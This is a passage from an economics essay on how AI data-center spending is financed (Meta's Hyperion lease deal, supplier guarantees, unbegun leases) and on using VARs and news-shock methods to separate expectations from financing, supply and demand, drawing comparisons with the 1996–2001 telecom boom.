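At each renewal date, Meta can leave part or all of the campus. Beignet's owners would then offer the vacated property for sale, and if it sold for less than a minimum set in the contract, Meta would pay the difference. Lenders can therefore expect their money back whether or not Meta stays, and Standard & Poor's rated the debt only one notch below Meta's own.

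Beignet pays for the construction, so the cost does not enter Meta's capex. The leases don't enter it either, because they last only four years each and so count as rent. Accountants count a renewal as an obligation only when the tenant is reasonably certain to renew, and a guarantee only when the tenant will probably have to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that Meta recognizes neither obligation on its balance sheet, although one of the two is certain to arise. If Beignet repays the debt evenly over the 20 years of leases, Meta's rent will have to include about $2.5 billion a year for the debt, which Meta will report as an operating cost from 2029.

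Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmarks for a modern campus, per megawatt, are $11 million for the facility, $2 million for power and $28 million for computing equipment. At those rates, Hyperion's buildings and power would cost $26 billion and its equipment $56 billion, so the $30 billion seems to cover mainly the buildings and power. If Meta buys the equipment itself, its capex will include the servers but not the campus. The test comparing spending on buildings and servers would then make Meta look as if it expected growth to slow.

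Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed in its own name for at least one percentage point less, saving more than $5 billion over the life of the bond. He thinks Meta accepts the extra cost to keep its share price high, because investors value it as a software company that needs little capital. The right to leave also has some value, though the guarantee removes most of it. If Van Nieuwerburgh is right about Meta's motive, managers expect shareholders to react to reported capex, so they have a reason to manage that figure, which analysts use to infer managers' beliefs.

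It is less clear whether lenders' enthusiasm caused the deal. Private credit funds had a lot of money to place, and without them Meta might have built a smaller campus or sold more bonds. But eager lenders do not usually charge more than the borrower's own bonds pay, so the deal's higher yield suggests that Meta wanted this form of funding enough to pay extra for it.

### Leases that have not begun

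Hyperion is one of many leases that hyperscalers have signed but not begun. According to PIMCO, such commitments grew from $675 billion at the end of February 2026 to $822 billion in the next set of quarterly filings. Microsoft's $196.6 billion was about a quarter of the later total. These figures add up future payments without discounting them. At a 6% discount rate, $822 billion paid evenly over 15 years is worth about $530 billion today, and less if the payments start later.

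The total responds to a change in plans years before capex does, but it is an imperfect measure of what hyperscalers expect. Developers usually need a signed lease before lenders will fund construction, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no public credit rating, in effect pay to use the hyperscalers' credit. Some of Microsoft's leases may therefore depend more on whether it thinks a few labs can pay than on its view of AI in general.

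Hyperscalers can also lease more space because private credit funds lend to developers at lower rates, which lets developers charge lower rents. Rents would help to separate this effect from a greater need for space. More leases at higher rents would point to tenants' need, while more leases at lower rents would point to cheaper funding or easier construction. Companies seldom publish rents for a single site, so outsiders can apply this test only to occasional deals.

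*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that leases, contracts and guarantees at seven technology companies have grown faster than their debt. The Federal Reserve counts more than $1 trillion of leases that have not begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the same companies had over $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets in mid-2026. Together these come to about $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank of England's estimate of $4 trillion for hyperscalers' debts and commitments. These totals include future payments for goods and services as well as debt, so they do not measure what the companies owe today.

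The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is more likely to spread. This would make shocks hardest to separate in a downturn. If investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue, lenders would probably pull back at the same time, the guarantees would fall due, and capex would drop because of both expectations and financing. The Bank also thinks AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide, which is another reason not to treat government bond yields as an outside influence on capex.

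### From a supplier's guarantee to a chip order

Chip makers also help fund their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to deploy Nvidia systems on a very large scale. According to Hepp, Nvidia also signed a $6.3 billion deal that month to buy, until early 2032, any data-center capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. Because Nvidia will pay for unsold capacity, lenders are more willing to lend to CoreWeave, which can use the loans to buy more Nvidia chips.

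In June 2026, two asset managers, Apollo and Blackstone, created a company that borrowed $35 billion to buy chips from Broadcom and rent them to Anthropic. The rent pays the interest and principal. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips, and if that doesn't cover the remaining debt, Broadcom pays the senior lenders the difference. Those lenders therefore charged a rate close to Broadcom's own borrowing rate. Junior lenders rely on the resale value of the chips, which is hard to predict.

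Broadcom records sales, Anthropic records rent but no debt, and none of the $35 billion appears in any hyperscaler's capex. An outsider who follows chip orders would naturally attribute the large new order to strong demand for AI.

Some of that demand may come from the guarantee. Suppose lenders would have charged Anthropic 10% without Broadcom's guarantee and 6% with it, and the chips lose a quarter of their value each year. The yearly cost of a dollar of chips falls from 35 cents to 31. The formula for desired capital then gives an order about 20% larger, even though no one's expectations about AI have changed. The supplier's revenue rises, its shares probably rise, and the chips sell at full price, so the financing shock looks like a demand shock in all of these figures.

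The recorded price is also misleading. If Broadcom sees a 10% chance that Anthropic will stop paying, and expects a $10 billion shortfall if it does, the guarantee costs Broadcom $1 billion on average. That is equivalent to a discount of about 3% on the chips, which no price index includes. An analyst who sees orders rise while prices hold steady would conclude that demand had shifted out, when part of the explanation was an effective price cut by the supplier.

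According to the Federal Reserve's report, such guarantees are common among chip makers and often come with equity stakes, a pattern the report calls circular financing. PIMCO distinguishes the demand that suppliers create this way from organic demand, which comes from businesses that find AI worth paying for. It compares the practice to the late 1990s, when telecom equipment makers lent money to their customers and demand looked more durable than it was.

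Suppliers reply that they fund the customers they expect to succeed. This argument has some merit because Broadcom loses money if Anthropic fails and, unlike most lenders, sees Anthropic's orders and plans years in advance. In the example, lenders would have charged an extra $1.4 billion in the first year alone to bear a risk that Broadcom values at $1 billion over the whole deal. If Broadcom's estimate is more accurate, the cheaper funding reflects the project's prospects and is not a financing shock.

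Profit margins weaken this reply. Suppose a supplier makes a chip for $40, sells it for $100 and expects to pay out $30 on its guarantee if the customer fails. It earns $60 if the customer succeeds and $30 if the customer fails, so it gains from the deal even if it is certain the customer will fail, provided the chip would otherwise have gone unsold. When chips are scarce, the supplier could sell the same chip for $100 to a hyperscaler that needs no guarantee, so it would offer Anthropic a guarantee only if it expected Anthropic to succeed or wanted to depend less on a handful of large buyers.

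Guarantees from the first half of 2026, when suppliers could sell everything they made, are therefore better evidence of belief in AI than guarantees suppliers offer once servers go unsold. Even the earlier guarantees were partly bets on particular customers. Hepp adds that Broadcom's promise is weakest when lenders would need it, because a collapse in demand for AI chips would hurt both Anthropic and Broadcom.

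## What the cases share and what a joint statistical model can add

The table lists eight kinds of evidence on why companies spend so much on AI. For each, it gives the shock the method comes closest to isolating, the explanation most easily confused with that shock, and whose beliefs the indicator reveals.

| Indicator | Shock isolated | Method | Main confounder | Whose beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
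| Capital spending, 2024–2027 | None on its own | Investment rule run backward | Strategic motive | Managers |
| Hyperscaler share prices after earnings | Expectations or strategic motive | Event study with sign rules | News about advertising and search | Shareholders |
| AI share prices after DeepSeek's R1 | Supply (cheaper computing) | Event study | News of a strong competitor | Shareholders |
| Treasury yields around model releases | Expectations of growth | Event study against random dates | Public finances and inflation | Bond investors |
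| GPU rents and chip orders | Current demand or supply | Signs of price and quantity | Rationing and hoarding | AI labs and other renters |
| Power contracts and capacity auctions | Expectations about the 2030s | Cost of walking away | Duplicate requests | Developers, utilities and the grid operator |
| Equipment spending after the 2025 tax law | Lower user cost | Motive and date of the law | AI growth in the same year | None directly |
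| Credit spreads, leases and guarantees | Financing | Signs of price and quantity | Guarantees by stronger companies | Lenders |

### Prices, commitments and spending totals

Capital spending is the least useful of the eight for telling shocks apart, because every shock raises it and it arrives late. Prices can move in either direction, so GPU rents and credit spreads can show whether demand or supply changed more. But some prices carry little information, such as PJM's capped capacity price and the posted GPU prices that hyperscalers seldom change.

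The more a commitment costs to cancel, the more it reveals about a company's expectations, as Ohio's payment rules for data centers showed. Its length also matters, because a company can rent GPUs for three months based only on what it expects this winter, but it needs a view of the 2040s to sign a 20-year power contract.

Analysts can isolate the effect of costs on capex better than the effect of expectations. The tax law was passed on a known date, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Nothing comparable changes expectations alone, since even a model release also brings news about competition, prices and who will profit. Much of the evidence on expectations therefore comes from subtracting the other causes, and the remainder includes every error in those subtractions. Suppose capex rises by $100 billion, and an analyst attributes $15 billion to taxes and $35 billion to component prices,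 each give or take $10 billion. The remaining $50 billion is uncertain by about $14 billion if the errors are independent, and it still combines expectations, current demand and rivalry.

A joint model estimates all the shocks at once, so that the explanation for capex also has to fit rents, share prices and spreads.

### How a vector autoregression works

A vector autoregression, or VAR, is a set of forecasting equations, one for each data series. Take hyperscaler capex and share prices. The capex equation might be

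capex growth = 2 + 0.5 × last quarter's capex growth + 0.1 × last quarter's share-price growth + surprise

If capex grew 10% last quarter and shares rose 5%, the forecast for capex growth this quarter is 7.5%. If capex actually grows 12%, the surprise is 4.5 points. The analyst estimates the forecast's coefficients by regression, usually on several past quarters, and does the same to forecast share prices.

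Each surprise mixes several shocks, and the next step is to separate them. Suppose the capex and share surprises each have a standard deviation of 1 point, and their correlation is 0.6. One explanation is a shock to spending plans that raises capex by 1 point and shares by 0.6, plus a separate shock that moves only shares, by 0.8. Another is a shock to investors' beliefs that raises shares by 1 point and capex by 0.6, plus a separate shock that moves only capex, by 0.8. Both explanations produce the same standard deviations and correlation.

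With two series and two shocks, the analyst can estimate three numbers from the data (two variances and a correlation) but needs four, the effect of each shock on each series. The analyst therefore has to make one assumption. Four series require six assumptions, and five series require ten.

After separating the shocks, the analyst runs the equations forward to calculate impulse responses, which show how each shock affects every series in later quarters. A variance decomposition gives the share of each series' unexpected movements that each shock causes.

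### How economists find news shocks

*Stock Prices, News and Economic Fluctuations* (Beaudry and Portier, 2004) is the best-known application to expectations. It uses postwar US data on share prices and total factor productivity, and separates the shocks in two ways, by looking for a shock that moves share prices but has no immediate effect on productivity, and by looking for the shock that drives productivity in the long run.

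If new technology always arrived as a surprise, the shock behind long-run productivity would raise productivity at once, so it would be unrelated to a shock that moves share prices but not current productivity. The two shocks turned out to be almost identical. Share prices seemed to rise on news of technology that would raise productivity a few years later. Consumption, investment and hours worked rose before productivity did, and the shock explained about half of business cycle fluctuations.

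Beaudry and Portier mention that share prices will also rise ahead of measured productivity if new technology comes built into new equipment that statisticians mismeasure. This is a serious possibility for AI, because its progress depends partly on chips that improve every year or two.

Barsky and Sims (2011), in *News Shocks and Business Cycles*, used a more flexible definition. They took the surprise in current productivity as one shock. From what was left, they chose the combination of surprises that best predicts productivity over the following ten years, and called it news. They tested the method on 2,000 artificial data sets, each 191 quarters long, from a model economy with known shocks. The median correlation between the recovered and true news shocks was 0.81.

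In actual US data, good news about technology raised consumption but lowered output, hours and investment at first. A standard explanation is that people who expect to be richer spend more and work less, which leaves less output to invest. Barsky, Basu and Lee (2014), in *Whither News Shocks?*, also found that investment typically falls at first. Good news about technology therefore doesn't necessarily raise investment across the economy. A single industry is different because it can draw money and workers from the others, but the disagreement is a reason to estimate the first response of capex to news from the data instead of assuming it.

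Both methods define news by what happens to productivity later. An analyst would need data up to 2033 to apply the ten-year version to the AI news of 2023. Barsky and Sims add that other shocks, such as a burst of research spending, also raise future productivity without raising it today, so their estimate is an upper limit on the importance of news.

### AI patents in the United Kingdom

Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025), in *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, avoided the wait by using patent applications as a sign of future technology. They labeled 1,165 UK patents by hand as AI or not, trained a classifier on most of them and applied it to about 543,000 patents from 1982 to 2022. Because firms may file more patents when they expect a boom, Evgenidis and Fasianos regressed the growth in AI filings on its own recent values and on Bank of England forecasts of growth and inflation. They used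 the unpredicted part as their instrument for AI news in a nine-series VAR.

A typical AI news shock raised UK productivity by up to 0.15%, output by 0.3% and investment by 0.6%. Share prices rose immediately, while output and investment peaked after about six quarters. Over six years, the shock accounted for about 14% of the unexpected movements in investment. The direction of these responses matches the findings of Beaudry and Portier rather than those of Barsky and Sims.

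Productivity also rose within the first quarter, which is odd for news about the future. Evgenidis and Fasianos attribute this to how quickly firms can adopt software. But the patent office normally publishes an application about 18 months after filing, so most firms and investors could not have read it by then. Firms that are already becoming more productive may simply file more patents. When Evgenidis and Fasianos also controlled for other kinds of patents, output, consumption and hours fell at first before rising.

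The classifier is another weak point. On a test set with roughly equal numbers of AI and non-AI patents, it caught 85% of the AI patents and wrongly flagged 23% of the others. In the full sample, it flagged about 190,000 patents, or 35%. Those error rates imply that about 19% of the patents in the sample were AI patents, and that fewer than half of the flagged ones were. The series probably tracks software and electronics in general as much as AI.

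A method from research on green technology could help with this. *Becoming Green* (Jaulín and Ramos, 2025) splits news from US green patents into a part shared with other patents and a part specific to green technology. The shared part behaved like ordinary good news, and productivity rose after seven or eight quarters. The green part raised consumer prices and lowered share prices, possibly because investors expected stricter climate policy. The same split for AI would separate general optimism about technology from news about AI itself. The AI news could also lower some share prices if AI threatens existing businesses.

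### Newspaper coverage of AI uncertainty

Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, measures uncertainty by the share of newspaper articles that mention AI and the economy and use words such as "risk" or "unpredictable". The index jumped when OpenAI released GPT-4 and when DeepSeek released R1. Reyes includes the index in a monthly VAR for the United States with share prices, wages, hours, employment and industrial production, using data from January 2016 to April 2025.

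The estimated effects depended on the instrument. When Reyes used the months in which the index was in its top 5%, share prices rose by about 0.6%, but those were also months of exciting news about what AI could do. When Reyes instead used only the part of the index that general coverage of AI and the economy could not explain, share prices fell by about 1.1% and stayed lower for three years, while hours and wages fell by up to 0.2%.

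The reversal is a useful warning that a single jump in attention to AI can contain both good news and greater uncertainty, which push share prices in opposite directions. The size of the fall is much less certain. General coverage explains 99% of the index, so the second instrument is the remaining 1%, and its link with unexpected share-price movements is weak enough that it could be chance. The top-5% instrument is also limited, since it marks only about six of the 112 months.

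Neither study includes hyperscaler capex, GPU rents or credit spreads, and the patent data stop in the year ChatGPT came out.

### A VAR for AI investment

A model of AI investment could track four quarterly series:

- hyperscaler capex, adjusted for component prices, with new leases counted from the day of signing
- the rental price of GPUs
- hyperscaler share prices relative to the rest of the market
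- the gap between AI companies' credit spreads and those of similar companies

Four series produce four surprises, so the model can separate at most four shocks, but at least five kinds of shock can raise spending. The price of long GPU contracts relative to the spot price would make a good fifth series, because it can separate expectations from current demand, which the other four series do poorly.

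The eight cases supply assumptions and instruments for each shock.

| Shock | Assumption or instrument | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Long GPU contracts rise relative to spot | Negotiated prices are mostly private |
| Current demand | Spot rents rise relative to long contracts | On-demand providers often ration instead of raising prices |
| Supply | Delays to power lines that PJM approved before the AI boom | Affects only a few places |
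| Financing | Credit spreads of borrowers outside AI; the January 2025 tax cutoff | AI companies now sell so many bonds that they affect everyone's spreads |
| Strategic motive | A company's shares and its rivals' shares both fall when it raises its budget | Higher component prices have the same effect |

The cases also limit how large some effects can be. Removing the whole credit spread would raise desired capital by no more than about 14%, so an analyst can discard any version of the model in which a small change in borrowing costs doubles capex. Kilian and Murphy similarly capped the elasticity of oil supply.

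A timing assumption can replace some of the sign restrictions. While chips are sold out, higher expectations cannot raise deliveries within the same quarter, so the analyst can set that effect to zero and require capex to rise within, say, two years. The assumption would have been reasonable in early 2026 but became doubtful in the autumn, when some AI companies had spare servers.

### One quarter, many answers

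A small example shows how wide a range of explanations these assumptions allow. Suppose that in one quarter real capex is 10% above the model's forecast, GPU rents 4% above and hyperscaler shares 6% above. Chips are available, so any shock can raise capex immediately. To keep the arithmetic short, the example includes only higher expectations (n), stronger current demand (d) and easier supply (s), each measured by how many points it adds to capex.

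Assume that each point of capex due to expectations comes with a 1% rise in share prices and no change in today's rents. Each point due to supply lowers rents by 1% and leaves shares alone. Each point due to demand raises rents by 1% and share prices by an unknown amount, c. Then

n + d + s = 10

d − s = 4

n + c·d = 6

| Effect of demand on shares (c) | Capex due to expectations | Due to current demand | Due to supply |
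|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 points | 4 | 0 |
| 0.40% | 4 points | 5 | 1 |
| 0.67% | 2 points | 6 | 2 |
| 0.86% | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1.00% | −2 points | 8 | 4 |

Every row reproduces the quarter exactly and satisfies the signs that theory predicts. The share of the rise in capex explained by expectations ranges from 60% to below zero. In the last row, companies became more pessimistic about AI's future but spent more because customers wanted more computing immediately.

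Changing the other assumptions widens the range. If each point due to expectations raises shares by 2% instead of 1%, the 4 points in the second row fall to 1.8. Adding credit spreads helps little, because good news about AI can move them either way and the model would also have to account for a financing shock. Long-contract prices would help more. If they rose relative to spot prices that quarter for reasons other than easier supply, expectations must have risen, which rules out the last two rows.

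The most direct way to narrow the table is to estimate c, for example from quarterly earnings reports, which show how far shares move when cloud revenue beats forecasts and spending plans stay the same. Until someone has a good estimate, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. Ben Zeev, who studies news about the technology for making investment goods, proposes a method that produces the entire set of models consistent with a VAR instead of picking one.

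### Thirteen quarters and five companies

GPU rental prices go back only about 13 quarters, whereas Barsky and Sims had 191 quarters of data. In a model with four series and the usual four quarterly lags, each equation has 17 coefficients and only nine quarters of data, so it can't be estimated without strong prior assumptions. With one lag, each equation has five coefficients and 12 quarters of data. Even with 12 quarters, two unrelated series will have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in ten.

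Monthly data would help with rents, share prices and spreads, but companies report capex only four times a year. Bayesian methods, which combine the data with the analyst's prior assumptions, will always produce an answer, but with so few quarters it will mostly come from the assumptions.

Treating the five hyperscalers separately gives five times as many observations but much less than five times the information, because the same news reaches all of them at once and they respond to each other. If Alphabet raises its budget and Amazon follows, the model has to distinguish between Amazon learning something about AI and Amazon fearing it would lose customers.

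Events that hit only one company are more useful. Owen Lamont found that after the oil price collapsed in 1986, oil companies also cut investment in their businesses that had nothing to do with oil. The oil price had little bearing on those businesses' prospects, so a shortage of cash was the likely reason. Meta's privacy penalty of October 2026 is a similar event, because it costs the company money without changing what AI will earn. If Meta now spends less than its rivals and nothing else explains the difference, financing matters even to very large companies. If Meta appeals, though, it may not have to pay for years.

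### When the model's surprises are old news

A VAR measures surprises relative to its own forecast. Hyperscalers tell investors months ahead roughly what they will spend, so a change the model did not forecast may be one that everyone in the industry already knew about.

Leeper, Walker and Yang (2011), in *Foresight and Information Flows*, work through the problem with taxes. In their example, people learn about a tax change two quarters before it takes effect and adjust their investment. This quarter's news concerns a tax that is further away, so it affects investment less than last quarter's news does, by a factor θ of about 0.27 with ordinary assumptions. An analyst who sees only the capital stock assumes the opposite, that the latest news matters most. The shock that the analyst recovers is then

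estimated shock = 0.27 × this quarter's news + 0.93 × last quarter's news − 0.25 × news from the quarter before + smaller terms

Only about 7% of the variation in the estimated shock comes from this quarter's news. More data of the same kind does not help. In simulations with larger models, Leeper and colleagues find that ignoring foresight can distort the estimated effect of taxes on output by hundreds of percent, or even give it the wrong sign.

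Suppose a company announces in October that it will spend much more on AI next year, and its shares fall that day. The spending appears in its accounts the following summer, when the share price hardly moves. An analyst whose model omits the October announcement would see a large capital spending surprise in the summer with almost no investor reaction, and wrongly conclude that shareholders do not care about the spending.

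The remedy is to add a series that contains the early information. Leeper and colleagues used the gap between yields on municipal bonds and Treasury bonds. Interest on municipal bonds is exempt from federal income tax, so the gap changes when investors expect tax rates to change. Adding it to an existing model changed the results greatly. In the new estimates, tax increases that people saw coming raised output for about three years before lowering it.

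Analysts' forecasts of next year's capex could serve the same purpose for AI, especially if recorded just before and after each company gives guidance. Purchase commitments and leases that have not begun would also help. These data bring the model closer to what investors know, but managers decide on a budget before they announce it, so some of what managers know will always be missing from it.

### True news and false optimism

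Even a model that dated every change in beliefs correctly could not show whether the new beliefs were right. Olivier Blanchard, Jean-Paul L'Huillier and Guido Lorenzoni made this point in a 2013 paper about news that arrives mixed with error, which economists call noise. If today's data were enough to identify a false signal, investors and managers would already have used the data and would not have believed the signal. An analyst with no more information than they have cannot identify it either.

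Suppose the return on new data centers next year will be 10% plus x, where x is unknown and typically about 10 points above or below zero. Managers get a signal, perhaps from their order books, equal to x plus an error of the same typical size. Half of the variation in the signal is error, so they estimate x as half the signal. A signal of +20 points makes them expect a return of 20% instead of 10%, and they build accordingly.

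| | True news | False optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | +20 points | +20 points |
| Return that managers expect | 20% | 20% |
| Return that arrives | 30% | 10% |
| Surprise next year | +10 points | −10 points |

Capex, share prices and spreads are the same in both columns until the return arrives. In *News or Noise?*, Chahrour and Jurado (2018) prove that any model in which people receive accurate advance news has an exact equivalent in which they receive noisy signals. False optimism in the noisy-signal model corresponds to good news followed by an equally large disappointment in the advance-news model, as in the last column.

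Chahrour and Jurado's result can be used to measure how much mistaken beliefs move economies, once outcomes are known. They apply it to three published models of the US economy. Noise accounts for 9% of the fluctuations in consumption in one and 57% in the model by Blanchard and his coauthors, where the original estimate was 44%. The share depends heavily on the model, even with decades of data on one country.

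Other economists are more hopeful about separating the two from ordinary data. In *Noisy News in Business Cycles* (2017), Forni, Gambetti and colleagues combine surprises from different dates and find that noise explains a sizable part of the fluctuations in output and investment. Benati, Eisenstat and Koop replied to Chahrour and Jurado that, under certain conditions, an analyst can recover both shocks from standard macroeconomic series. Any such method needs a record of what followed each burst of optimism. For AI, that record is a few years long, and most of the data centers planned since 2022 have not yet had time to succeed or fail.

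### The telecommunications boom of 1996–2001

The US telecommunications boom is a good test because the outcome is known. Congress opened local and long-distance markets to more competition in February 1996, and new carriers raced to lay fiber-optic cable across the country.

| Series | During the boom | When it turned |
|---|---|---|
| Technology share prices (Nasdaq Composite) | Rose about fivefold between the start of 1996 and the peak | March 10, 2000; down by half by the end of the year |
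| Credit spread on risky company bonds | About 3 points in early 1997, about 5 in early 2000 | Widened during 2000 to about 9 points |
| Spending on communications equipment | Up by roughly three quarters from 1996 to 2000 | Late 2000; down by more than a quarter by 2002 |
| Price of long-distance network capacity | Fell steeply | Continued to fall after the boom |

Share prices began to fall more than half a year before spending did, and spreads widened while carriers were still building. Spending lagged because projects take time to build, and carriers had already ordered equipment and signed contracts. In the autumn of 2000, capital spending would have suggested that confidence was at its height.

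Prices also gave a false alarm in the autumn of 1998, when the Nasdaq fell by about 30% and spreads on risky bonds roughly doubled after Russia defaulted on its debt. Both recovered, and the building continued for two more years. Wang and Chen cite research finding that a sharp run-up in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily mean lower average returns.

The joint model would have been partly right. Until 1999, spending and share prices rose while capacity prices fell. That fits companies building ahead of expected demand, but it also fits easier supply, since new equipment could send far more data through the same fiber. In 2000, spending was still rising, but capacity prices and share prices fell and spreads widened. Theory predicts this pattern for a race between rivals. It would also appear if investors had lost faith in the projects and carriers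 were only finishing what they had started, and both explanations are probably true.

The share of the boom that rested on false optimism is easier to judge, because internet traffic is measurable. Carriers and investors widely repeated a claim that traffic doubled every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department included it in a 1998 report. The claim had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated in 1998 that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold if it doubled every 100 days, compared with eightfold if it doubled every year.

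The evidence against the optimists was therefore public two years before share prices fell, though it appeared in measurements of use, not in any financial series. The optimists were right that people would eventually need enormous amounts of capacity but wrong about how soon. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2002 that carriers were using only 2.7% of the fiber in the ground. That figure exaggerates the mistake, because extra strands cost little once a company has dug the trench.

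Capital spending figures also became unreliable near the end. From 2001, the carrier WorldCom recorded at least $3.8 billion of ordinary operating costs as capital spending to make its profits look larger. It went bankrupt in July 2002.

AI differs from telecommunications in ways that would show up in the model. GPU rents rose for most of 2026, whereas the price of network capacity fell throughout the telecom boom, so current demand explains AI spending much better than it explained fiber spending. Hyperscalers also have large profits from other businesses, while many of the new telecom carriers depended on risky bonds and loans from their suppliers. However, surplus AI equipment would be worth less than surplus fiber, because fiber stayed usable during the years it could take traffic to catch up, while a server loses much of its value in that time even if nobody uses it.
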